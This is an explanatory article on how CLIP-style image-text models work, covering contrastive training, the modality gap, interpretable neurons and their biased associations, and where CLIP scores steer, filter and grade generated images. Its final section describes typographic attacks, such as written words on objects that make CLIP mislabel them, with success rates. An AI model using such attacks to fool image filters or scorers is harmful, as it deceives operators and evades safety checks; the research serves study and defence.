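# How CLIP-style image-text models work inside, and what this means for guiding, filtering and scoring generated images

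## What does a CLIP-style model compute, and where is its score used?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns text into an embedding of the same length. The two embeddings are similar when the text suits the image. Other groups have since trained many models with the same design, and the term "CLIP-style model" covers them all.

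Before CLIP, most image classifiers learned a fixed set of categories from hand-labelled photographs, such as the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, the standard benchmark. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, instead collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text, so that anything people write about pictures could serve as a label. The trained model gives a single score for how well any image fits any sentence. Engineers soon used this score for tasks the model wasn't trained on, such as steering image generators, filtering training data and grading finished images. How well it works for these tasks depends on what the image encoder responds to, which researchers have been investigating by studying the encoder's internals.

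### Training on pairs

OpenAI first trained a model to write out each image's caption word by word. A 63-million-parameter language model trained this way took three times as long to learn to recognise ImageNet classes as a much simpler model that predicted only which words the caption contained, regardless of order. OpenAI then replaced prediction with matching, in which the model only has to identify which caption belongs to which image, and this made learning another four times as efficient.

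The procedure starts with a batch of N images and their N captions. The image encoder and a linear projection turn each image into an embedding, the text encoder and its own projection do the same for each caption, and the software scales every embedding to length one. It then computes the cosine similarity for all N × N pairings:

$$s(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

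Here M stands for an encoder with its projection. The CLIP score is this cosine, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Training raises the score of the N true pairs relative to the N² − N false ones. For image i, the loss treats the captions in the batch as the options of a multiple-choice question and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

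$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The loss for that image is −log p_i. The same calculation is repeated for each caption, with probabilities taken over the images, and the final loss is the mean of the two directions. This loss is called InfoNCE. The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in score affects the probabilities.

Take a batch of two, with invented scores:

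| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" |
|---|---|---|
| photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| photo of the bicycle | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Dividing by τ = 0.01 turns the dog photo's two scores into 30 and 27. This difference of 3 gives the right caption a probability of 0.953 and a loss of 0.049. The bicycle photo's scores differ by 5, which gives a probability of 0.993 and a loss of 0.007. For each caption, the right photo scores 4 higher than the other, which gives a probability of 0.982 and a loss of 0.018. The average loss is 0.028 for the photos and 0.018 for the captions, and the batch loss is the mean of the two, 0.023. This loss is already small, although no pair's original score is above 0.31.

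Adding 0.5 to all four scores leaves the loss unchanged, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Setting τ to 1 lowers the dog photo's probability for the right caption to 0.51, barely better than chance. So a low temperature lets the model separate right captions from wrong ones with score differences of a few hundredths.

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 pairs and learned τ during training. It started at 0.07 and ended at 0.01, the minimum they had to set to keep training stable.

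### Zero-shot classification

A trained CLIP model can classify a dataset's images without any labelled examples from that dataset, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", embeds the sentences, and picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the image. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

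A class name alone can be ambiguous, which is one reason to use the template. ImageNet, for example, has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine. Text found next to images on the web is also seldom one word long, so a full sentence looks more like the training data. The template alone added 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, and averaging the text embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5. Only the wording changed, which suggests that the score measures fit to a particular phrasing as well as to a concept.

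Performance was also uneven. Zero-shot CLIP did poorly at counting objects, at classifying satellite images and at judging the distance to the nearest car.

### Two kinds of image encoder

OpenAI trained five models with a ResNet as image encoder and three with a vision transformer. Research on CLIP's insides has used both kinds.

A ResNet is a convolutional network that slides small filters over the image, then more filters over the results, and ends with a grid of feature vectors, one for each region. An ordinary ResNet averages these vectors, but CLIP's version uses attention pooling instead. A single attention layer forms a query from the grid's average, compares it with each position, and takes a weighted sum of the positions. In model names like RN50x4, the last number is the compute relative to a ResNet-50.

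A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. ViT-B/32, for example, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, each 32 pixels wide. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the model adds a code for the patch's position to it. The model also adds one extra token, the class token, which starts as the same learned vector for every image. Its final state becomes the image embedding.

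The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in ViT-B/32. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write one layer as two additions (leaving out a normalisation step):

$$\hat Z^{l} = \mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1}) + Z^{l-1}, \qquad Z^{l} = \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l}) + \hat Z^{l}$$

Z holds all the tokens, and its running total is called the residual stream. Each layer computes a result from the stream and adds it back without overwriting what is already there.

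Multi-head self-attention (MSA) moves information between tokens, using several attention heads in parallel. For the class token, each head assigns a weight to every token in the image, with the weights summing to one. It then multiplies each token's vector by the head's own matrix and adds up the weighted results. The MLP that follows is a small network that processes each token separately, and its hidden units are the "neurons" of a vision transformer. After the last layer, multiplying the class token's final state by a matrix P projects it into the shared space, giving the image embedding.

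Everything the embedding contains about a particular picture therefore reached the class token through attention heads. The MLPs can transform what is already in a token, but they can't move information from the patches to the class token.

The text encoder is also a transformer, with twelve layers in its base size. It accepts at most 76 tokens, each a word or part of a word. The embedding comes from the encoder's state at the end-of-text token.

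### The modality gap, or why a good match scores 0.3

Cosine similarity can reach 1, but in practice even a perfect caption doesn't come close. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports that image captions graded with ViT-B/32 generally scored from roughly zero to about 0.4, and never below zero. A score of 0.3 indicates a good match and does not mean that the caption is 30 per cent correct.

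The geometry behind this is called the modality gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with short descriptions written by people. The images filled one region of the space and the captions another, with no overlap. Every embedding has length one, and the centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart. This distance limits how high matched pairs can score on average. For two vectors of length one with cosine similarity s, the squared distance is 2 − 2s. The average squared distance between partners can't be less than the squared distance between the two centres, so the average similarity of matched pairs can't exceed about 0.66. The rest of the shortfall comes from images and captions that don't line up within their own regions.

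Each region is also narrow. Two randomly chosen images had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 at the final layer of CLIP's vision transformer, and two random captions had 0.51 at the end of the text encoder. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, also found that image-image and text-text pairs scored higher than image-text pairs for ViT-B/32 on COCO. A photograph of a dog will typically score higher against an unrelated photograph of a kitchen than against the words "a photo of a dog". Ranking image-image and image-text scores together therefore doesn't work, but ranking several texts for one image still does, because every text lies across the same gap from the image.

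Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues proposed that the two encoders' embeddings start out in different narrow cones because their random starting weights differ, and that the contrastive loss then keeps them apart. To test this, they trained one model from an ordinary start and another whose embeddings they had first moved together. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in the ordinary model and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the other, so training opened a gap where almost none had existed. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) removed the suspected causes in a simulated ideal case, still found a gap at the end of training, and suggested calling it a "contrastive gap" instead.

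The cleanest experiment is in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026), which gave two encoders identical starting weights and fed both only pictures of handwritten digits, so they received the same kind of data. At a temperature of 0.01, the two encoders' outputs still drifted 0.75 apart, far enough for a linear classifier to identify every time which encoder had produced a vector. At temperatures of about 0.09 and above, the distance stayed near 0.07.

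They attribute this to the loss. Real encoders can't rank every pair correctly. When a wrong caption outscores the right one, the penalty is roughly the difference between the two scores divided by τ, or about 100 times the difference at τ = 0.01. Training can reduce this penalty without improving any rankings by moving all the scores towards their common mean. In the embedding space, this places the captions close together at some distance from the images.

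In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) varied how many attributes the captions of synthetic images named, and traced the gap to an imbalance of information in the data. A caption mentions only two or three of the things a photograph shows, and the image encoder has no information about which ones those will be. This account is compatible with the squeezing argument, which needs errors that training cannot remove, because such sparse captions cause many of those errors.

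Yi and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the rest. They prove that minimizing the contrastive loss closes the gap if the embeddings can use the whole space, and they attribute the gap to images and texts collapsing into different subspaces. But the proof assumes that the loss reaches its minimum with every example in one batch. Mager and colleagues also predict no gap for perfect encoders. For the imperfect encoders people use, the temperature experiments seem to be a better guide.

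Schrodi and colleagues found that two of the embedding's dimensions are enough to separate images from texts perfectly, but the trained model did worse at its tasks when they deleted the dimensions that contribute most to the gap between the two. Raising the temperature also lowers accuracy. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO at a temperature of 0.70, the gap shrank to 0.02, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 15.5%, against 51.9% for the same fine-tuning at the usual low temperature. A modified loss, which occasionally uses other images as well as captions as the wrong answers for an image, reduced the gap to 0.12 and reached 54.0% on ImageNet. So accuracy doesn't seem to require the gap, though it does seem to require something like the low temperature that produces it, and the original CLIP weights come with both.

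### Where the score is used

At each step of CLIP guidance, software computes how to change the image, or a partly generated version of it, to raise its score with the prompt, then changes it slightly in that direction.

A method that needs less computation is to generate many images from different random starting noise and keep the one with the highest score. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of search and a hybrid that also uses the gradient of a score to adjust the starting noise.

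The score can also be used as a reward when training a generator, which shifts the generator's weights towards images that score well. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, and the model's average CLIP score rose from 0.225 to 0.343. That is a very large increase, because CLIP scores above 0.4 are rare.

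Filtering applies to both a generator's training data and its output. Dataset builders drop web image-caption pairs that score too low, and operators compare finished images with the embeddings of unwanted subjects and block the close matches.

The last use is evaluation. Researchers report a generator's average score as a measure of how well it follows its prompts, often using CLIPScore, a rescaled version published by Hessel and colleagues.

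All five uses run CLIP's image encoder on a picture. Many generators, however, use only CLIP's text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, passes the user's prompt through the text encoder and feeds the resulting vectors to the network that produces the image, without running CLIP's image encoder or computing a score. Findings about neurons or attention heads in the image encoder are therefore of little help in understanding how such a generator processes its prompt, unless someone adds guidance, selection or a filter.

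Newer models have replaced CLIP for some uses. Google's SigLIP keeps the two encoders but replaces the multiple-choice question with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-text pair; a second version appeared in 2025. For judging generated images, many researchers prefer models trained on human choices between pictures. Two of the best known are built on CLIP. Kasaei and colleagues describe HPS as CLIP fine-tuned on people's preferences, and PickScore as a larger CLIP model adapted in the same way. Three of the five rewards compared in the 2026 experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (plain CLIP, HPSv2.1 and PickScore) started from a CLIP image encoder.

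## What do single neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond to?

Some neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond to a subject such as Spider-Man in photographs, in drawings and in pictures of written words. OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported these and called them multimodal neurons.

These neurons are in the final convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNet encoders. The layer produces a feature vector for each region of the image, and each position in the vector counts as one neuron across all regions. Goh and colleagues did most of their work on RN50x4, a mid-sized model with about 2,560 of these neurons. Only the attention pooling step comes between these neurons and the embedding, so they are a good place to look for what the CLIP score depends on. Most neurons in a vision transformer act through further attention layers, which makes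 their effect harder to trace.

The team found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model it examined. It also found similar neurons in a version that OpenAI had trained to write captions instead of matching them to images. Training on images paired with text therefore seems to be enough to produce these neurons, even without the contrastive loss.

### How to examine a neuron

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of images through the encoder and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. This can mislead, because the top images may have several things in common. If they all show beaches, the neuron might respond to sand, to open sky or to swimwear.

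Feature visualisation creates a synthetic image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Software starts from random noise, computes how each pixel should change to raise the neuron's activation, changes the image slightly in that direction and repeats. The final image often activates the neuron more strongly than any photograph does.

This works badly for a neuron that responds to many different kinds of image, because the software either blends them into nonsense or draws only one. Goh and colleagues got round this with "faceted" feature visualisation, which steers the picture towards a chosen theme such as faces, text or architecture. They first trained a linear classifier on an earlier layer to tell images of the theme from ordinary ones. Then they maximised

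$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

where g turns the image x into the earlier layer's activations, f turns those into the neuron's activation, and w holds the classifier's weights. The product g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) estimates how much each earlier activation contributes to the neuron. The second term therefore favours images that activate the neuron by way of features typical of the theme. For an emotion neuron, the face theme brings out an expression, such as a smile or wide eyes.

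The team also rendered English words as images and ranked them by how strongly they activated each neuron. This test doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so if a picture of the word "spider" activates a neuron, the image encoder must have picked up the word from the shapes of its letters.

### Spider-Man and other neurons

Neuron 244 of RN50x4 responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes and of real spiders, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it with a person-detecting neuron in Inception-V1, an older image classifier. The Inception-V1 neuron responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

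They sorted the CLIP neurons they could interpret into families by hand. Some examples:

| Neuron | What activates it |
|---|---|
| Happiness | smiles, and words such as "joy" |
| Yellow | the colour, and the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon" |
| Jesus Christ | crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him, his written name |
| Northern Hemisphere | bears, moose, coniferous forest, the northern third of a world map |
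| Finance | piggy banks, and the string "$$$" |
| "-ing" | words with similar spelling, in various sizes and rotations |

Other families of neurons respond to brands, holidays, art styles, religions, fictional universes, or several copies of the same thing. OpenAI also mentions a neuron that responds to signs of digital alteration.

About 4% of RN50x4's neurons respond mainly to a geographical region, though a looser definition could raise this to as much as 8%. They respond to the region's place names, architecture, clothing and wildlife, and to the faces of its most common ethnic group. Many also respond to the part of an unlabelled world map where the region is.

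The encoder's ability to read is mostly limited to the Latin alphabet. One neuron responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and even the Indonesian "Selamat". The team found no case where the encoder linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. Chinese or Arabic writing does activate the neurons for the matching regions, so the encoder recognizes where the script comes from.

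The neurons a model learns depend partly on chance. Every model had an Australia neuron, but not every model had one for the UK. Donald Trump was the only person for whom every model had a neuron, perhaps because OpenAI collected the training data in 2019. A particular neuron in RN50x4 may therefore have no counterpart in another CLIP model, even when the general pattern holds.

Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the final layer to estimate how common interpretable neurons are. They judged 76% interpretable and another 18% polysemantic, meaning that these neurons respond to several unrelated things, each of which made sense separately. They couldn't interpret the remaining 6%. The 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure runs from 64% to 88%, which accounts for the small sample but not for the chance that other people would have judged the same neurons differently.

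### The Donald Trump neuron

A neuron's strongest activations are rare, so a label based on them may not fit its behaviour the rest of the time. Goh and colleagues therefore studied a few neurons over their full range. For the Trump neuron they collected about 650 images at evenly spaced activation levels, and a person sorted them into categories without seeing the activations. Finding images for the most extreme levels can require searching through millions.

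More than 90% of the images that activated the neuron above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, including caricatures, effigies and political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. Activations this high are less unusual than they would be under a bell curve, because neuron activations have much thicker tails. People who had worked closely with Trump, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activated the neuron more weakly.

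The lowest activations came from images of rappers, the video game Fortnite, rainbow flags and Martin Luther King Jr. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the team also searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each. These reliably produced activations about three to six standard deviations below zero. The network sets negative activations to zero before passing them on, so these responses don't reach the embedding through this neuron, but they do show which associations training built into its weights.

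The 90% figure measures how often a very strong activation means Trump, not how often a picture of Trump produces one. To partly address the second question, the team searched for photographs of various public figures giving a speech at a microphone, compared the neuron's typical response to each person, and found that photographs of Trump activated it most.

In a second study of this kind, Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for the "East Africa" neuron, although the word that activates it most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations were far more common and seemed to come mostly from images of people of African descent. A label based on the top images would be about nationality, but on a typical photograph the neuron is closer to an ethnicity detector. The medium range matters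 more when the score is used to filter or rank ordinary pictures.

### How neurons combine

CLIP can recognise far more things than it has neurons, so most concepts must involve several neurons. To see how few are needed, Goh and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes from the final-layer neurons, with most of its weights forced to zero. Using about three neurons per class on average, the classifier had the right class among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time. This is poor for an ImageNet classifier, but well above the 0.5% expected from random guessing.

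The weights were easy to interpret. Bird neurons supported the classes for magpies, jays and albatrosses, and a string-instrument neuron supported guitars, violins and banjos. The neurons roughly formed a hierarchy like the one ImageNet takes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns from general to specific, although CLIP was not trained on that hierarchy. Some groupings were less conventional, such as the water-related classes linked by an underwater neuron.

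The same approach works for sentences. Attention pooling weights the regions differently for each image, but apart from that it only multiplies by fixed matrices. If one ignores the changing weights, the score of an image with a text is roughly

$$s \approx \frac{x^{\top} W t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

where x holds the neurons' activations, t is the text embedding and W is a fixed matrix. For a given sentence, Wt is a list with one number per neuron, and each number says how much that neuron's activation adds to the sentence's score or takes away from it.

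Goh and colleagues computed these lists for emotion words, using prompts such as "i am feeling {emotion}". They then used sparse logistic regression to find the few neurons that best distinguished one emotion from the others, and manually removed some that responded to pairs of letters or words. The resulting combination for "jealous" was success plus grumpy, for "bored" it was relaxed plus grumpy, and for "intimate" it was soft smile plus heart minus sick.

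Because the formula is an approximation, they tested it by running a blank image through the encoder and raising the activation of the top neuron for each emotion word. The score for that word went up. This is better evidence than a set of matching pictures because it shows that the neuron can change the score. But the test covers only the top neuron in each combination, and a blank image is an unusual input.

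If these sums are right, an image that shows success and a grumpy face could score higher for "jealous", even when nobody in it looks jealous.

### Concepts without a neuron

CLIP can often tell that a photograph comes from San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood it shows. But OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco neuron, and the city didn't break down neatly into neurons for things like "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lies along a direction, meaning a weighted mixture of many neurons, or in some more complicated arrangement.

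Only a few of the people CLIP recognises have their own neuron. CLIP represents the rest with combinations of related neurons. The Trump neuron, for example, helps to represent Mike Pence. So a subject can affect CLIP's score even if it has no neuron of its own, and a list of what single neurons respond to is not a complete list of what the encoder recognises.

Polysemantic neurons pose the opposite problem, because each one responds to several things. In older networks the combinations often look arbitrary. For example, one Inception-V1 neuron responds to both cars and cat heads. In CLIP the meanings are often superficially linked, as in a neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined". They suggest that the concepts may have been hard to tell apart early in training, or that sharing neurons lets the network represent more concepts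 than it has neurons, an idea known as superposition. They also say the links could be coincidence, since any two concepts can overlap in many ways.

Some of the associations are offensive. OpenAI reported a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that responds both to dark-skinned people and to gorillas. The problem extends beyond single neurons. Goh and colleagues fed the encoder pictures of words and subtracted the average activation over 10,000 words from each word's activation, to remove what all pictures of black text on white have in common. The result for "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with the result for "Muslims", the highest for any word that didn't contain "terror".

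The emotion sums contain similar associations. The sum for "accepted" includes a neuron for LGBT symbols, "pressured" includes one for Asian culture, and "confident" includes one for overweight people. A generator steered towards "a confident person" could therefore raise its score by changing the person's body. But having a neuron for a sensitive subject needn't lead to prejudice. Goh and colleagues give the example of a neuron for hate speech and sexual content, which might help the model match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it.

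### Can people predict what a neuron does?

When we call something a Spider-Man neuron, we predict how it will behave on images nobody has checked. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people make such predictions. Online workers saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that weakly activate it, then had to say which of two new images activates it more. The experiment covered nine vision models, including a CLIP ResNet-50 and a CLIP vision transformer, with about 84 randomly chosen units in each and 30 people per unit.

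When the two new images were the most extreme in the dataset, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They did no better on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1). The researchers then made the task harder for two models, one of them the CLIP ResNet-50, by choosing new images from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply, and it fell almost to chance when people had only feature visualisations.

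This is a serious problem for labels based on top images, but it doesn't refute the 76% figure. Zimmermann and colleagues drew units from many layers, while Goh and colleagues sampled only the last one, and people found later layers easier to predict in both CLIP models. The test also used ImageNet photographs, mostly of objects and animals. A neuron that responds to a politician or a holiday might look incoherent on those photographs but make sense on the web images CLIP learned from. Still, 76% is a best case, because Goh and colleagues judged the neurons themselves and took them from the layer where interpretable ones are most likely.

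Feature visualisation can also mislead, because a visualisation can be unrelated to what a unit does on real photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), the researchers modified Inception-V1 so that the visualisations of its units showed the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than half a percentage point. Nobody suspects OpenAI of modifying CLIP in this way.

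They then examined the unmodified network. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat. In the first two thirds of the layers, however, the activations from a cat photograph were about as different from those from a cat visualisation as from those from a photograph of a flower or a pizza. They recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

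Goh and colleagues' main claims meet that standard reasonably well. The Trump study used real images and a labeller who couldn't see the activations, and an intervention supports the emotion sums. They also predicted from the neurons' response to text that writing misleading words on objects would make the model misclassify them, and it did. The evidence is weaker for the many other neurons in the catalogue, whose labels are based on a visualisation, some top images and a few words.

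Even a well-tested label doesn't show whether the encoder needs the neuron. Other neurons respond to comics, costumes and superheroes, and together they might be enough to match an image of Spider-Man with his name. Testing this would require switching the neuron off and checking whether the score falls.

### The comparison with the human brain

Goh and colleagues compared their discovery to one in neuroscience. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, that responded to very different pictures of the same person and in some cases to the person's written name. The best-known example responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry, and to her written name. Neuroscientists now call these neurons concept cells.

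Goh and colleagues were wary of using that term for CLIP because they thought it would encourage people to read too much into the artificial neurons. They preferred to compare the neurons to the topics that language models learn, since the neurons also respond to things associated with their main subject. For instance, a Barack Obama neuron responds weakly to Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron responds weakly to pictures of breakfast.

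Human neurons also have associations, but of a different kind. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) describe a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. They think this reflects personal experience rather than a category like "actors in *Friends*". Such links can form within hours, when a patient sees two unrelated things together. CLIP has a *Friends* neuron that responds to Aniston, but this neuron looks much more like it represents the category. CLIP's associations come from captions written by many people and stay fixed once training ends.

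Concept cells can also fire without a picture. For *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026), Niediek, Reber and colleagues recorded 1,415 units (single neurons or small groups) in 17 epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. Of these units, 314 responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, and only 86 of the 314 also responded to the written name of the picture's subject. In the hippocampus and amygdala, such cells became more active while patients recalled a story containing the cells' preferred subject, before the picture appeared. Neurons in an image encoder cannot do this, because they respond only to the current image and store nothing from earlier ones.

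fMRI scans can't show how closely CLIP's neurons resemble concept cells in the brain, because they are too coarse to pick out single cells. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) used such scans to compare networks such as CLIP with the hippocampus, so it could only compare whole patterns of activity. Those patterns can be similar even if no neuron in CLIP has a counterpart in the brain.

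Neuroscientists also disagree about what the human cells encode. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* describes recordings from 1,204 neurons in 15 patients. It uses visual features taken from an artificial neural network to argue that these cells respond to objects with similar features. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject a similar account of cells that respond to faces. They point out that the study behind it showed each picture only once, and that the cells responded after about 438 milliseconds, which they consider too late for visual perception and more typical of memory.

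## How often does a written word override what an image shows?

Goh and colleagues predicted that misleading words would make CLIP mislabel objects. To test this, they put a handwritten "iPod" note on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP's zero-shot classifier labelled the photograph "iPod". They called this a typographic attack, in which someone adds words to an image and the model scores those words above what the image depicts.

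Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, write the weakness as an inequality:

$$P\big(F(T(x, y_{\text{text}})) = y_{\text{text}}\big) \gg P\big(F(T(x, y_{\text{text}})) = y_{\text{img}}\big)$$

Here x is an ordinary image with the true label y_img, T adds the word y_text to it, and F is the classifier. To meet the condition, F must choose y_text much more often than y_img over many attacked images. Even a model that mislabels one attacked image in five doesn't meet it.

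Most experiments report simpler numbers. The success rate is the share of attacked images that get the attacker's label, and the drop in accuracy is the decrease in the share of images classified correctly. These can differ when the classifier has many labels, because a word can push an image into a third category. With only two labels, every new error gives the image the attacker's label.

### Testing attack words on ImageNet

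To measure how often a written word overrides the image, Goh and colleagues took 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and printed a word eight times on each, using the same font and the same eight arbitrarily chosen places on every image. They tested RN50x4, the model whose neurons they had studied. The results below come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the image encoder's features using ImageNet's labelled photographs. It doesn't use CLIP's text encoder.

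Without added words, the classifier labelled 74.2% of the images correctly. An attack succeeded if the target class became the top guess, and images the classifier had already put in that class didn't count.

| Added text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
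| "$$$" | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attacks in the study reached a 97% success rate. In one example, the top label for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. After the team added the word "pizza" to the photograph eight times, the probability of "pizza" was 83.7% and the probability of "Chihuahua" was 1.5%.

With 1,000 images, chance accounts for at most about three percentage points either way, so the differences between the words are real. But these are not typical words. Goh and colleagues found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons that are sensitive to text, and found "shark" and "pizza" by searching all the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked well as attacks. The table shows how well carefully chosen words can work, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of a random word.

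### Why some words work better than others

How often a written word overrides the image depends partly on how closely the word is tied to the target class. The neuron that responds to waste containers also responds to "trash", "waste" and "garbage", which all refer to much the same object. The piggy-bank neuron responds to "price" and "cheap" as well as to dollar signs, so its connection to piggy banks is looser.

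Competition between similar classes probably affects the success rates too. ImageNet has several kinds of shark and several kinds of cat. If "meow" makes the classifier choose "tabby" instead of "Siamese cat", the attack counts as a failure even though the word has changed the answer. The success rates for "shark" and "meow" may therefore understate how often the word overrode the image.

The effect also depends on the word's size, color and surroundings. Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tried many variations on individual pictures. A small "bike" on a photograph of a Model T car lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, while "mountain bike" and "oxcart" in larger letters did change it. CLIP chose "meat loaf" when those words were written on an empty crossword grid, but when other words surrounded the grid, it did so only if the letters were large. On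 a picture of a French loaf, black letters changed the label but red ones didn't.

Spelling mattered in some cases and not in others. "Beetle" written on an apple produced the label "bee", but changing "Granny" to "Grannie" in text added to an image was enough to make the prediction match the picture instead of the text. These are single examples, and some change two things at once (the larger words on the car were also different words). They suggest what to test but don't show how often a written word overrides the image.

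Added text can push a model towards an attacker's chosen class without naming that class. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* describes a search for unrelated text and graphical symbols that have this effect, as brand names and logos might. Some combinations succeeded every time, and attacks found on one model worked on others with up to 90% effectiveness.

A written word can also help CLIP classify an image correctly. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort added a handwritten label with the correct class to every test image in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. When he put "BIRD" on a picture of a dog, CLIP chose "bird", but a deliberately computed change to the pixels, too small for people to see, could then switch the answer to "frog".

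### The comparison with the Stroop effect

People also have trouble ignoring words. When they name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, they are slower and make more mistakes if the word names a different colour, such as "green" in red ink. This is called the Stroop effect, after the psychologist J. R. Stroop, who published his experiments in 1935.

Goh and colleagues used CLIP as a zero-shot classifier to classify pictures of this kind by colour. It made errors very often when the word and the colour disagreed. They point out that CLIP can't slow down for a harder picture as people do, because it performs the same computation for every image.

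CLIP also differs from a person in a Stroop experiment, who knows that the task is to name the ink colour and can try to ignore the word. CLIP's image encoder receives only the image, so it produces the same embedding whether the user wants to know the colour, the word or the object. Better labels can change which texts that embedding is compared with, but they can't reduce the writing's effect on it.

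### Handwritten notes on real objects

The ImageNet test used one model and eight printed copies of a word at a time. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test. Nine people photographed objects at home, in shops and in traffic, each object next to a single sticky note with an unrelated English word, the "attack word", written on it. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 different objects and 206 attack words.

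Each photograph comes in three versions. One has the handwritten note, one has the note painted over in its own colour to hide the word, and one has the same word added back digitally in a standard font. The scene is otherwise the same, so any difference in accuracy must come from the writing.

For each image, the software compares the scores for the object's name and the attack word, and picks the one with the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In an example illustrating the method, a clock with a note saying "taxi" gets 87.6% for "taxi" and 12.4% for "clock". At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, that split would correspond to a difference of only 0.02 between the two CLIP scores.

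Across 99 CLIP-style models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with handwritten words and 36 with printed ones. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) cites the first figure both as "26%" and as 26 percentage points. Percentage points is correct, but the difference is small here because most models start close to 100%.

Thirteen of the 99 models lower the average drop. They were trained on small or medium-sized datasets and lost almost no accuracy when the note was added, and some did slightly better. The weakest of them were right only about 73 to 76% of the time on the clean photographs, so they were poor at recognising objects and probably couldn't read either. Without these thirteen models, the average drop rises to 30 points.

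| Image encoder | Training data | Word hidden | Handwritten | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | OpenAI | 98.2% | 32.9% | 26.4% |
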